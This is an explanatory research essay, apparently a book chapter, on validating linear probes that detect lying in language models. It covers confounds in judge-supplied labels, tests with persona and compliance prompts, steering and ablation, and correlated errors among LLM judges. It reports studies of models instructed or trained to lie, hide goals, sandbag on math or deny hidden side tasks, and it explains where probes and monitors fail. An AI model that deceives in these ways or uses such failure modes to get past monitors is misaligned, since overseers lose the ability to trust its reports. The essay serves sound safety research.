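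Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger nonlinear probe was barely better than the linear one at predicting grammatical labels but much better at memorizing, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo, although the linear probe also memorized a lot. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer comes first. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). The first layer's accuracy may be higher only because that layer makes individual words easier to recognize.

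*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) uses the same control, with one random tag per word. A weaker version shuffles the labels of individual examples, so memorizing them doesn't help on new data. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a study of how a model represents ten emotions, a probe trained on shuffled labels was 10.6% accurate, close to the 10% expected by chance. The probe trained on the real labels reached 63.6%, and a TF-IDF classifier reached 54.6%. Word cues were therefore enough to achieve about 83% of the probe's gain over chance, which the shuffled-label control did not reveal.

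Neither version would detect the problem with the secrecy probe. Random labels show whether a probe can learn an arbitrary pattern, but the judge's labels follow a rule that the activations represent, so the probe can fit them without memorizing anything. A linear probe with high selectivity can therefore learn a systematic label error as easily as the target.

### Rereading a sample of labels

A person can check the labels directly by rereading some of the transcripts, but the size of the sample limits what this can show. If a reviewer reads 100 random examples and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 3%, since at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no mistakes about 5% of the time.

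A reviewer can learn more from what the mistakes have in common than from how many there are. In the earlier example, the judge who goes by secrecy mislabeled 10% of the transcripts, so a reviewer who reads 100 would find about ten mistakes. All of them would be honest replies under secrecy prompts or lies without a secrecy prompt. If the errors were random, only about one in ten would be of these kinds. The reviewer has to think of secrecy to notice the pattern, but this is fairly easy when comparing the ten transcripts side by side.

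Rereading only the examples where the probe's prediction differs from the label is an efficient way to find random labeling errors, because a good probe doesn't reproduce them. But it misses the errors that the probe has learned, since its predictions match the labels on those examples.

von Klinski and colleagues had a person review their whole dataset. They started with 1,630 questions whose answers had already passed an automated judge. After the first author had read them and the team had balanced the yes and no answers, 1,486 were left. The losses were uneven: 27 of 145 questions for a phrenologist character went, but none of the 110 for an astronomer who believes that the Sun goes around the Earth.

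When a label describes a belief, a second reader mostly repeats the first reader's assumptions because there is no outside source to check. The reviewer could look up whether the Earth is round, but not whether the Aldermere model took its instructions as fact.

### Data from another teacher

A probe that detects its target should also work on data that other people collected and labeled differently. Wang and colleagues trained probes on one set of harmful prompts, and the probes detected only 0% to 43% of the prompts in two other sets.

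In a small experiment in 2026, a researcher working alone trained probes on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and tested whether they worked across datasets. The experiment used three of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' datasets, covering role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the training dataset, but 0.468, slightly below chance, over 30 tests on a different dataset. Probes trained on role-play mostly ranked the sandbagging replies in reverse, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273. Llama 3.3 70B had written all the replies and the smaller models only read them, so the result doesn't contradict the high scores on the larger model.

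Such a failure has several possible causes, and the same researcher tested one. The role-play replies are free conversation, while the sandbagging replies answer multiple-choice questions. The researcher replaced each sandbagging reply with a fixed sentence that gave only the chosen answer, and kept the original labels. The table gives the AUROC on one 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Tokens averaged | Original replies | Fixed sentence |
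|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The reversal disappears on the original replies if the probe reads only the last four tokens, and the fixed sentence helps one probe but harms the other. Format and choice of tokens can therefore change a transfer score a great deal. The labels were also a problem, because an item's question set alone predicted its label with an AUROC of 0.946. This is only an illustration from one researcher and one model, but it shows why a single transfer score is hard to interpret.

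A poor transfer score also doesn't show that the model lacks the information. Jayabahu compared probes retrained for each of 14 system prompts with a single probe trained under another prompt and left unchanged. On rival trials, the retrained probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, and the unchanged probe from 0.875 to 1.000. Retraining caused the wide range, but someone who saw only the retrained probes' scores might have concluded that some prompts erased the truth from the model. An unchanged probe can also do worse than retrained ones. When the model had to work out the secret bit from a comparison, one probe trained on stated bits fell to 0.282, while retrained probes reached 1.000.

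Good transfer to a second dataset is reassuring only if that dataset's labels have different faults from the first's. On new data where lies and secrecy prompts are unrelated, the secrecy probe would have an AUROC of 0.75, which could be mistaken for partial success. If the second dataset also featured characters told to protect a secret, the probe might transfer almost perfectly while still detecting the same confound.

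### Test sets that oppose the target and the confound

The most direct test for a suspected confound is to build examples in which it predicts the wrong label. For the secrecy probe, these would be lies told without a secrecy prompt and honest replies given with one.

The direction formula predicts the result. The secrecy probe's direction was 0.8u + v, where u represents lying and v represents a secrecy prompt. It therefore gives a lie without a secrecy prompt a score of 0.8 and an honest reply with one a score of 1.0. If we ignore the noise, its AUROC on this test is 0. If v were half as long, the AUROC would be 1. The test therefore shows which feature influences the score more, but it can't show that the weaker one has no influence. A probe with an AUROC near 0 may still contain a lot of information about lying.

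This is also why a score below chance doesn't mean a model has hidden or lost the truth. Jayabahu used rewards to train a Gemma model to give a rival the wrong bit every time. On rival trials, a probe trained only on ally trials ranked the true bit with an AUROC of 0.006. The prescribed answer on those trials is always the opposite of the true bit, so the same scores ranked the prescribed answer with an AUROC of 0.994.

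### Fifteen personas and three suspected confounds

Von Klinski and colleagues built the most thorough tests of this type for lie detectors. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B system prompts for 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Each model answered every question both in character and as a helpful assistant, which produced 8,916 responses.

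Several probes did much worse once both answers followed the character's prompt, so that the prompt no longer revealed the label. The researchers suspected three confounds, because the character's prompt makes the false answer the more probable one, the obedient one, and the one that fits the character's beliefs. In the original pairs, the true answer had been more probable 83% of the time on Llama. The researchers built a separate test for each confound, in which the confound and the truth point to different answers.

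- For likelihood, the model sees a quiz in which false answers earn points and earlier answers were mostly false. In all 100 test pairs, the false answer to the next question is the more probable one.
- For persona belief, the prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. It adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
- For compliance, the prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]". Other examples demand parentheses, so the type of bracket reveals nothing.

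The table shows how well seven of the ten probes ranked true answers as more honest than false ones on Llama, measured by AUROC.

| Training data | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the character's prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
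| "Did you lie?" after instructed answers (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes and no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

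Three of these probes fall below chance when both answers follow the character's prompt. In that test, one answer always comes from a different prompt, which might by itself cause the drop. To check this, the researchers placed both answers after the helpful-assistant prompt instead. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991, and the probe from opposite instructions scored 0.819. Text from another prompt is therefore not enough to explain the failures, although all three confounds favor the true answer in this second test.

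In the compliance column, almost every earlier probe ranks a wrong answer in the right brackets as more honest than a right answer in the wrong brackets. We would expect this ranking if honesty meant doing as asked in the training data. The one exception, built from the question "Are you being deceptive?", had the opposite problem, scoring only 0.196 when each answer followed its own prompt.

But the three tests don't fully explain the results with the characters. The DolusChat probe fails the compliance test badly but still scores 0.901 under the character's prompt, even though the true answer there is also the disobedient one. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scores at least 0.990 on all three tests but 0.171 under the character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign of further, unidentified confounds. The results also depend on the model as well as the training data.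 Probes trained on DolusChat scored 0.032 on the compliance test for Llama and 0.989 for Gemma 3.

### Training on orders to answer wrongly

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the probe in the last row as an attempt at a repair. They started with true and false statements, plain and negated, which the model gives in reply to "Please state a fact." A false statement in this data also fails to do what the user asked. They then added yes/no questions with a system prompt that orders the wrong answer. For example, the prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. Both answers go into the training data, with "Yes" labeled honest and "No" labeled deceptive. The obedient answer is now the false one, and it gets over 99% of the probability that the model gives to the two answers.

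These questions make up a third of the training data, which isn't enough to balance compliance. If a false reply to "Please state a fact" counts as disobedience to the same degree, two thirds of the honest examples and one third of the deceptive ones are obedient. That leaves a difference of one third, so a difference-in-means probe would keep some of the compliance direction. Von Klinski and colleagues used logistic regression, which also has to classify the new questions correctly and can't do so by tracking compliance.

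They also tested their changes one at a time. Much of the improvement on the characters came from the choice of token. An earlier truth probe, trained on statements outside any chat, read the last token of the statement and scored 0.607 with both answers under the character's prompt. Reading the token that marks the end of the turn raised this to 0.898. Putting the statements in a chat format changed little. Adding the orders to answer wrongly then raised the score from 0.885 to 0.976, and raised the score on the compliance test from 0.105 to 1.000.

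The perfect scores on the three confound tests are weak evidence about other confounds, because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to remove these three, as they acknowledge. The characters are a fairer test because none of them appears in the training data, but likelihood and compliance are also reversed in that test. With both answers under the character's prompt, the new probe scored 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on the other Gemma model. The DolusChat probe scored higher on Gemma 3, at 0.934, and the new probe scored only 0.693 there for the wizard.

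The researchers also dropped every question the assistant got wrong, so the tests with the characters can't show whether the probe follows the truth or the model's usual answer.

Jayabahu's game allows a similar repair. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials ranked the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000 on the model where the ally-only probe had scored 0.006. They had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. Both repairs also need examples in which the model says something false and the correct label is certain. Such examples are easy to get for a fact about oxygen or a secret bit, but for a spokesperson who lies without being asked to keep a secret, someone would first have to establish that the reply is a lie.

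### Changing the activations

In the remaining tests, researchers intervene in the model. They steer it with the probe's direction, or remove that direction from its activations, and see whether its behavior changes. If removing a "lying" direction makes the model stop lying, that suggests the probe has found lying.

Of these tests, only an intervention can show whether the direction affects the model's behavior, and often it has no effect. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for directions that predict when a model will give up its answer. One direction had a score of 0.632, clearly better than with shuffled labels, and another had a score of 0.710, but removing either one changed nothing. Removing a third, with a score of 0.778, lowered the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points.

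An intervention can fail even when the probe has the right target, because the best direction for reading a property can differ from the best one for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains this with a standard result about linear classifiers. If Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class and Δμ is the difference between the class means, the best linear probe under the usual assumptions is w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, while the classes differ along Δμ.

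Suppose lying raises the first of two numbers in an activation by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Both numbers have a variance of 1, and their noise has a correlation of 0.9. The best probe then has weights proportional to (1, −0.9), because subtracting 0.9 times the second number removes most of the noise from the first. Steering the model by adding (1, −0.9) to the activation would lower the second number, which lying does not do, and might disturb something unrelated. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect on later layers. This improved steering substantially and reduced median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

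The effect of a probe's direction on the output should also be compared with that of a random direction, because pushing activations in any direction can change the output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the share of outputs in the target category by 6.6 percentage points at one strength. The probe's direction raised the share by 23.7 points relative to the random direction, and lowered it by 17.8 points when reversed.

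### Why a successful intervention leaves the name open

Suppose we add the secrecy direction v to the Aldermere model's activations, and the model then denies the lead more often. A request for secrecy would have the same effect, since a spokesperson who wants to keep a secret has a reason to lie. "Lying" is still the wrong name for v, even though adding v increases denials. Adding the probe's actual direction, 0.8u + v, would also increase denials, but the result wouldn't show how much of the effect came from u and how much from v.

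Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that steering shows that a direction gives some control over behavior, but not that the model represents honesty along that direction. The direction may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. The researchers checked 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and found that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supported.

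Removing a direction has the same limitation. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), erasing a single direction reduced the detection of correct answers to chance in all five models tested, which shows that detection depended on that direction. Erasing v would likewise reduce the secrecy probe to chance, whatever we call v.

Jayabahu's steering results show how easily a probe's direction can be misnamed. In a model instructed to lie to rivals, steering along the direction from the probe trained on both ally and rival trials changed how often the model truthfully reported a 1, with rates between 37% and 52% at different strengths. When the true bit was 0, the model never became truthful. A push towards answering "1" would produce the same pattern, because that answer is truthful only when the bit is 1. The direction from the less accurate ally-only probe had more influence, with rates between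 16% and 93%. In the model trained through rewards, steering along the direction that predicted the true bit perfectly made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

To decide whether to call a direction "secrecy" or "lying", researchers need a situation where the two would lead to different behavior. For Aldermere, they could ask the steered model for a recipe that the company keeps confidential but has no reason to lie about. A secrecy direction should make the model decline to share the recipe, while a lying direction should make it give a false one or deny that one exists. If the judge who supplied the original labels also grades the replies, that judge will count every new sign of secrecy as a lie, and the intervention will seem to confirm the labels.

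## Does combining teachers remove their errors?

Keeping only the replies on which two teachers agree removes errors that only one of them makes. Suppose two teachers label replies as lies or honest, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of replies and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They agree on 68% of replies, and about 94% of those labels are right. If their errors coincide, they agree on every reply, and only 80% of the labels are right.

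Most pairs of teachers fall in between. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, both teachers are right on 64% + 16%·ρ of replies and both are wrong on 4% + 16%·ρ.

| Error correlation ρ | Replies on which they agree | Accuracy on those replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 94% |
| 0.21 | 75% | 90% |
| 0.56 | 86% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |

In this table, more agreement goes with less accurate labels. But two teachers that are each right about 92% of the time and make independent errors could also agree 86% of the time, so the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell whether teachers are accurate or just similar.

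### Estimating accuracy from agreement

With a third teacher, it's possible to work out each one's accuracy without knowing the right answers, as long as their errors are independent. Two teachers have only one agreement rate, which isn't enough to determine two accuracies. For example, a rate of 68% fits two teachers that are each right 80% of the time, or a perfect teacher and one that is right 68% of the time. Three teachers have three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies.

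*Fast and Three-rious* (2020) calls this the triplet method. Let a₁ be twice the first teacher's accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. Let m₁₂ be twice the agreement rate between teachers 1 and 2, minus 1. If each teacher is equally accurate on lies and honest replies, and their errors are independent, then m₁₂ = a₁a₂, and likewise for the other pairs. Solving the three equations gives

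a₁ = √(m₁₂ · m₁₃ / m₂₃)

If the agreement rates are 74%, 66% and 62%, the m values are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula gives a₁ = 0.8, so the first teacher is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the other two. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so we also have to assume that the teachers are better than chance.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a method for estimating the error rates of people compiling patient records when the true answers are unavailable. The method gives each observer a separate error rate for each true answer. It estimates the true answers from the current error rates, updates the error rates using those answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

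Later work, called weak supervision, applies such methods to labels from many inexpensive, imperfect rules. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022) notes that these rules often depend on each other in practice, although some methods assume that they don't. *Losses over Labels* (2022) notes that the accuracy estimates it uses rely on another strong assumption, that all classes are equally common. That assumption would be badly wrong for lies in ordinary conversations.

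Shared errors can distort estimates of teachers' accuracy. Suppose two LLM judges and a third teacher are each right 80% of the time, and only the judges' errors are correlated, with ρ = 0.56. The judges agree with each other on 86% of replies and with the third teacher on 68%. From these rates, the triplet formula estimates each judge's accuracy at 92% and the third teacher's at 71%. Giving more weight to teachers with higher estimates would therefore give too much weight to the judges' shared mistakes and too little to the only teacher that could correct them.

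### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

LLM judges are unlikely to make independent errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives several reasons, including shared training text, similar architectures and reused prompt templates.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much errors overlapped among nine language-model judges from seven developers. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority vote of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right about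 99.98% of the time.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel provided only about as much information as 2.7 independent judges. On the full set, Dawid and Skene's method was 70.7% accurate, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

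Choosing judges from different companies doesn't reliably prevent shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each came from two different developers. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on a test of picking the better reply. These judges were 91% to 93% accurate, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

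Errors were much less correlated between frontier models and small open models (0.07). Adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the small judges were also wrong more often, and the mixed panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

Multiple-choice questions show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%. A vote of 15 models in that study was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When the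 only labels are "lie" and "honest", two judges that are both wrong always agree, so the only thing to measure is how often they are wrong about the same replies.

All these studies had an answer key. Without one, researchers can measure how similar the judges' votes are but not how similar their errors are. Even with a key, a low correlation between errors can be misleading. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference answers on 20% of a dataset, choosing items where a group of judges with a known bias strongly supported the wrong reply. The judges' votes stayed the same, but the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The panel therefore appeared equivalent to 6.0 independent judges instead of 3.4, even though its majority vote had become less reliable.

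### Keeping only the labels that agree

The simplest way to combine two teachers is to keep only the examples they agree on. *MUCH* (2025), a benchmark of hallucinated claims, kept only replies for which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed on every claim, which left 60.8% of the claims. Two people then labeled samples. Their agreement with each other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.922 after filtering and 0.797 before. Their agreement with the GPT labels was only 0.821 and 0.848. One explanation is that the two GPT models, which come from the same developer, make some of the same mistakes, which this filter can't remove.

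Intersecting can also preserve a confound while making the labels more accurate. Suppose lies make up 90% of replies to prompts that ask for secrecy and 10% of other replies. The judge who labels replies by whether the prompt asks for secrecy is then right 90% of the time. If a second teacher is right on a random 80% of replies, the labels on which the two agree are 97% correct. But every reply they both call deceptive has a secrecy prompt, and no reply they both call honest has one, so Δc is still 1.

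A difference-in-means probe trained on the agreed labels has the direction 0.95u + v. If u and v are equally long and at right angles, this probe still ranks an honest reply under a secrecy prompt above a lie told without one. A probe trained on the 80% teacher's labels alone has the direction 0.6u + 0.48v and correctly ranks the lie higher. Those labels are much less accurate than the agreed labels, but they include correctly labeled counterexamples. The secrecy judge mislabels every counterexample, so the two teachers agree only on the counterexamples that the 80% teacher also mislabels.

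Cases where teachers agree also tend to be easy. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that easy examples tend to have high annotator agreement. Suppose half the replies are easy, and two teachers are each right on 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones, with independent errors within each half. They would agree on 91% of the easy replies and 55% of the hard ones, and 22% of the labels they agree on for hard replies would be wrong. A test set containing only replies on which the teachers agree would therefore overstate how well a probe does on all replies.

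The lost cases aren't always the hardest ones. In *PADMÉ* (2026), LLM filters removed examples on which human annotators disagreed, but the annotators' average confidence barely changed, from 1.49 to 1.51 out of 2.

### Using one teacher to filter another's examples

A filter can add information if it checks something different from the original judgment. For example, labeling a model's statement a lie requires both records showing that the statement is false and the model's answers to neutral prompts, which show whether it can give the correct answer.

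*Telling FIBS* combines a constructed scenario with a judge. Some agents receive a hidden side task and others only an ordinary task. The judge finds the step at which an agent starts its side task, and that step and all later ones count as positive. All steps by agents without a side task count as negative, so the judge's mistakes can't make any of them false positives.

For models trained to hide a goal, the same study keeps a lie only if a monitor that reads the model's reasoning also flags it. This removes denials the model may not have known were false, but also lies that leave no trace in the reasoning, as in Cooney and colleagues' belief-verified models.

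A filter removes far fewer errors when it shares the first teacher's blind spots. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 language models check labels. All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid labels, and only 2% were caught by every model. The problem may be worse when the model that checks the examples is related to the one that wrote them. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes how such a relationship can inflate evaluation scores.

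The filter's own accuracy is also easy to overstate. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a language model relabeled generated examples of concepts such as ambition. Human annotators started with 397 examples and labeled 360 of them with confidence, and the model was 98% accurate on those 360. If it only guessed on the other 37, its accuracy on the full set would be about 94%.

### Training on one teacher and testing on another

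Testing a probe on a second teacher's labels can reveal errors it learned from the first, without discarding any training examples, but it doesn't remove them. Suppose two teachers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. A perfect probe matches the second teacher's labels 80% of the time. A probe that copies the first teacher scores lower, at 68%, because that is how often the two teachers agree.

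If the teachers' errors are correlated, the copy can score higher instead. It does so once ρ exceeds 0.375, or about 0.46 for teachers that are right 92% of the time. The three frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were about that accurate, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If judges' errors about lying are as strongly correlated, a probe tested on a second frontier judge's labels would score higher by copying the first judge.

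*Telling FIBS* uses more distant teachers. Its probes were trained mostly on statements that contradict something earlier in the transcript.

 The researchers then tested them on falsehoods that the transcript alone can't reveal, with labels from other sources.

| Test | Source of the labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Politically sensitive questions | An LLM judge from another developer, clear cases only | At least 0.98, except on the smallest model |
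| Denials of a hidden goal, five models | The training, a judge and a reasoning monitor | 0.90–0.997 |
| The same, two models with a secret about the user's gender | The same | 0.81 and 0.83 |
| The same, a model trained to do badly at math | The same | 0.63 |

These scores are better evidence than a high score on held-out examples from the training data. But the probes may add little to questioning the model directly. On the hidden goals, the model's probabilities of admitting or denying a lie had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

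A low score doesn't show which teacher is wrong. The researchers argue that the math model may not believe it has the hidden goal when asked, in which case its denials aren't lies. When they put an example of the behavior in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, but if researchers blame the labels whenever a probe fails, the second teacher can no longer serve as a test.

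### Which teachers make different mistakes?

Measuring whether teachers' errors are correlated requires trusted labels. Researchers don't have such labels for beliefs, so they have to judge from how each teacher works whether two teachers are likely to fail on the same examples.

| Teacher | Main cost | What it can label | Likely shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | Little per example | Anything the text reveals | With other judges and with models that write examples |
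| Independent records | Little if the record exists, otherwise a lot | Facts about the world, including an agent's actions | Few with language models |
| Contrast pairs | Writing matched versions | Anything a change of wording can switch | With scenarios, if the model doesn't take its instructions as fact |
| Sampled behavior | Several answers per question | Consistent answers and uncertainty | With any check that relies on the model revealing its belief |
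| Constructed scenarios | Design and checking | Behavior that is rare in ordinary use | With contrast pairs and with judges that read the same instructions |
| Anomaly detection | A trusted set of replies | Anything that makes activations unusual | With probes that read the same activations |

An agent's command log and an LLM judge are a promising pair of teachers. The log shows whether the tests passed, and the judge decides whether the agent's report says they did. Faults in the log are largely unrelated to mistakes the judge makes in reading the report. Together they can label false reports, but only about what the log records.

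Records and sampled answers also fail for different reasons, since most mistakes in a record are unrelated to the model. Together they can be used to label lies about well-known facts, but only by dropping everything the model gets wrong.

People are a useful check on an LLM judge when the labels describe properties of the text. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice the estimate for the nine language models, though this assumes the annotators are interchangeable. Human labels cost more, but a small sample can be enough to expose a judge's recurring mistakes.

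None of these pairs solves the Aldermere case, where it is unclear whether the model took its instructions as fact. A log would record only what the spokesperson wrote, and a panel of people would read the same instructions the judge read.
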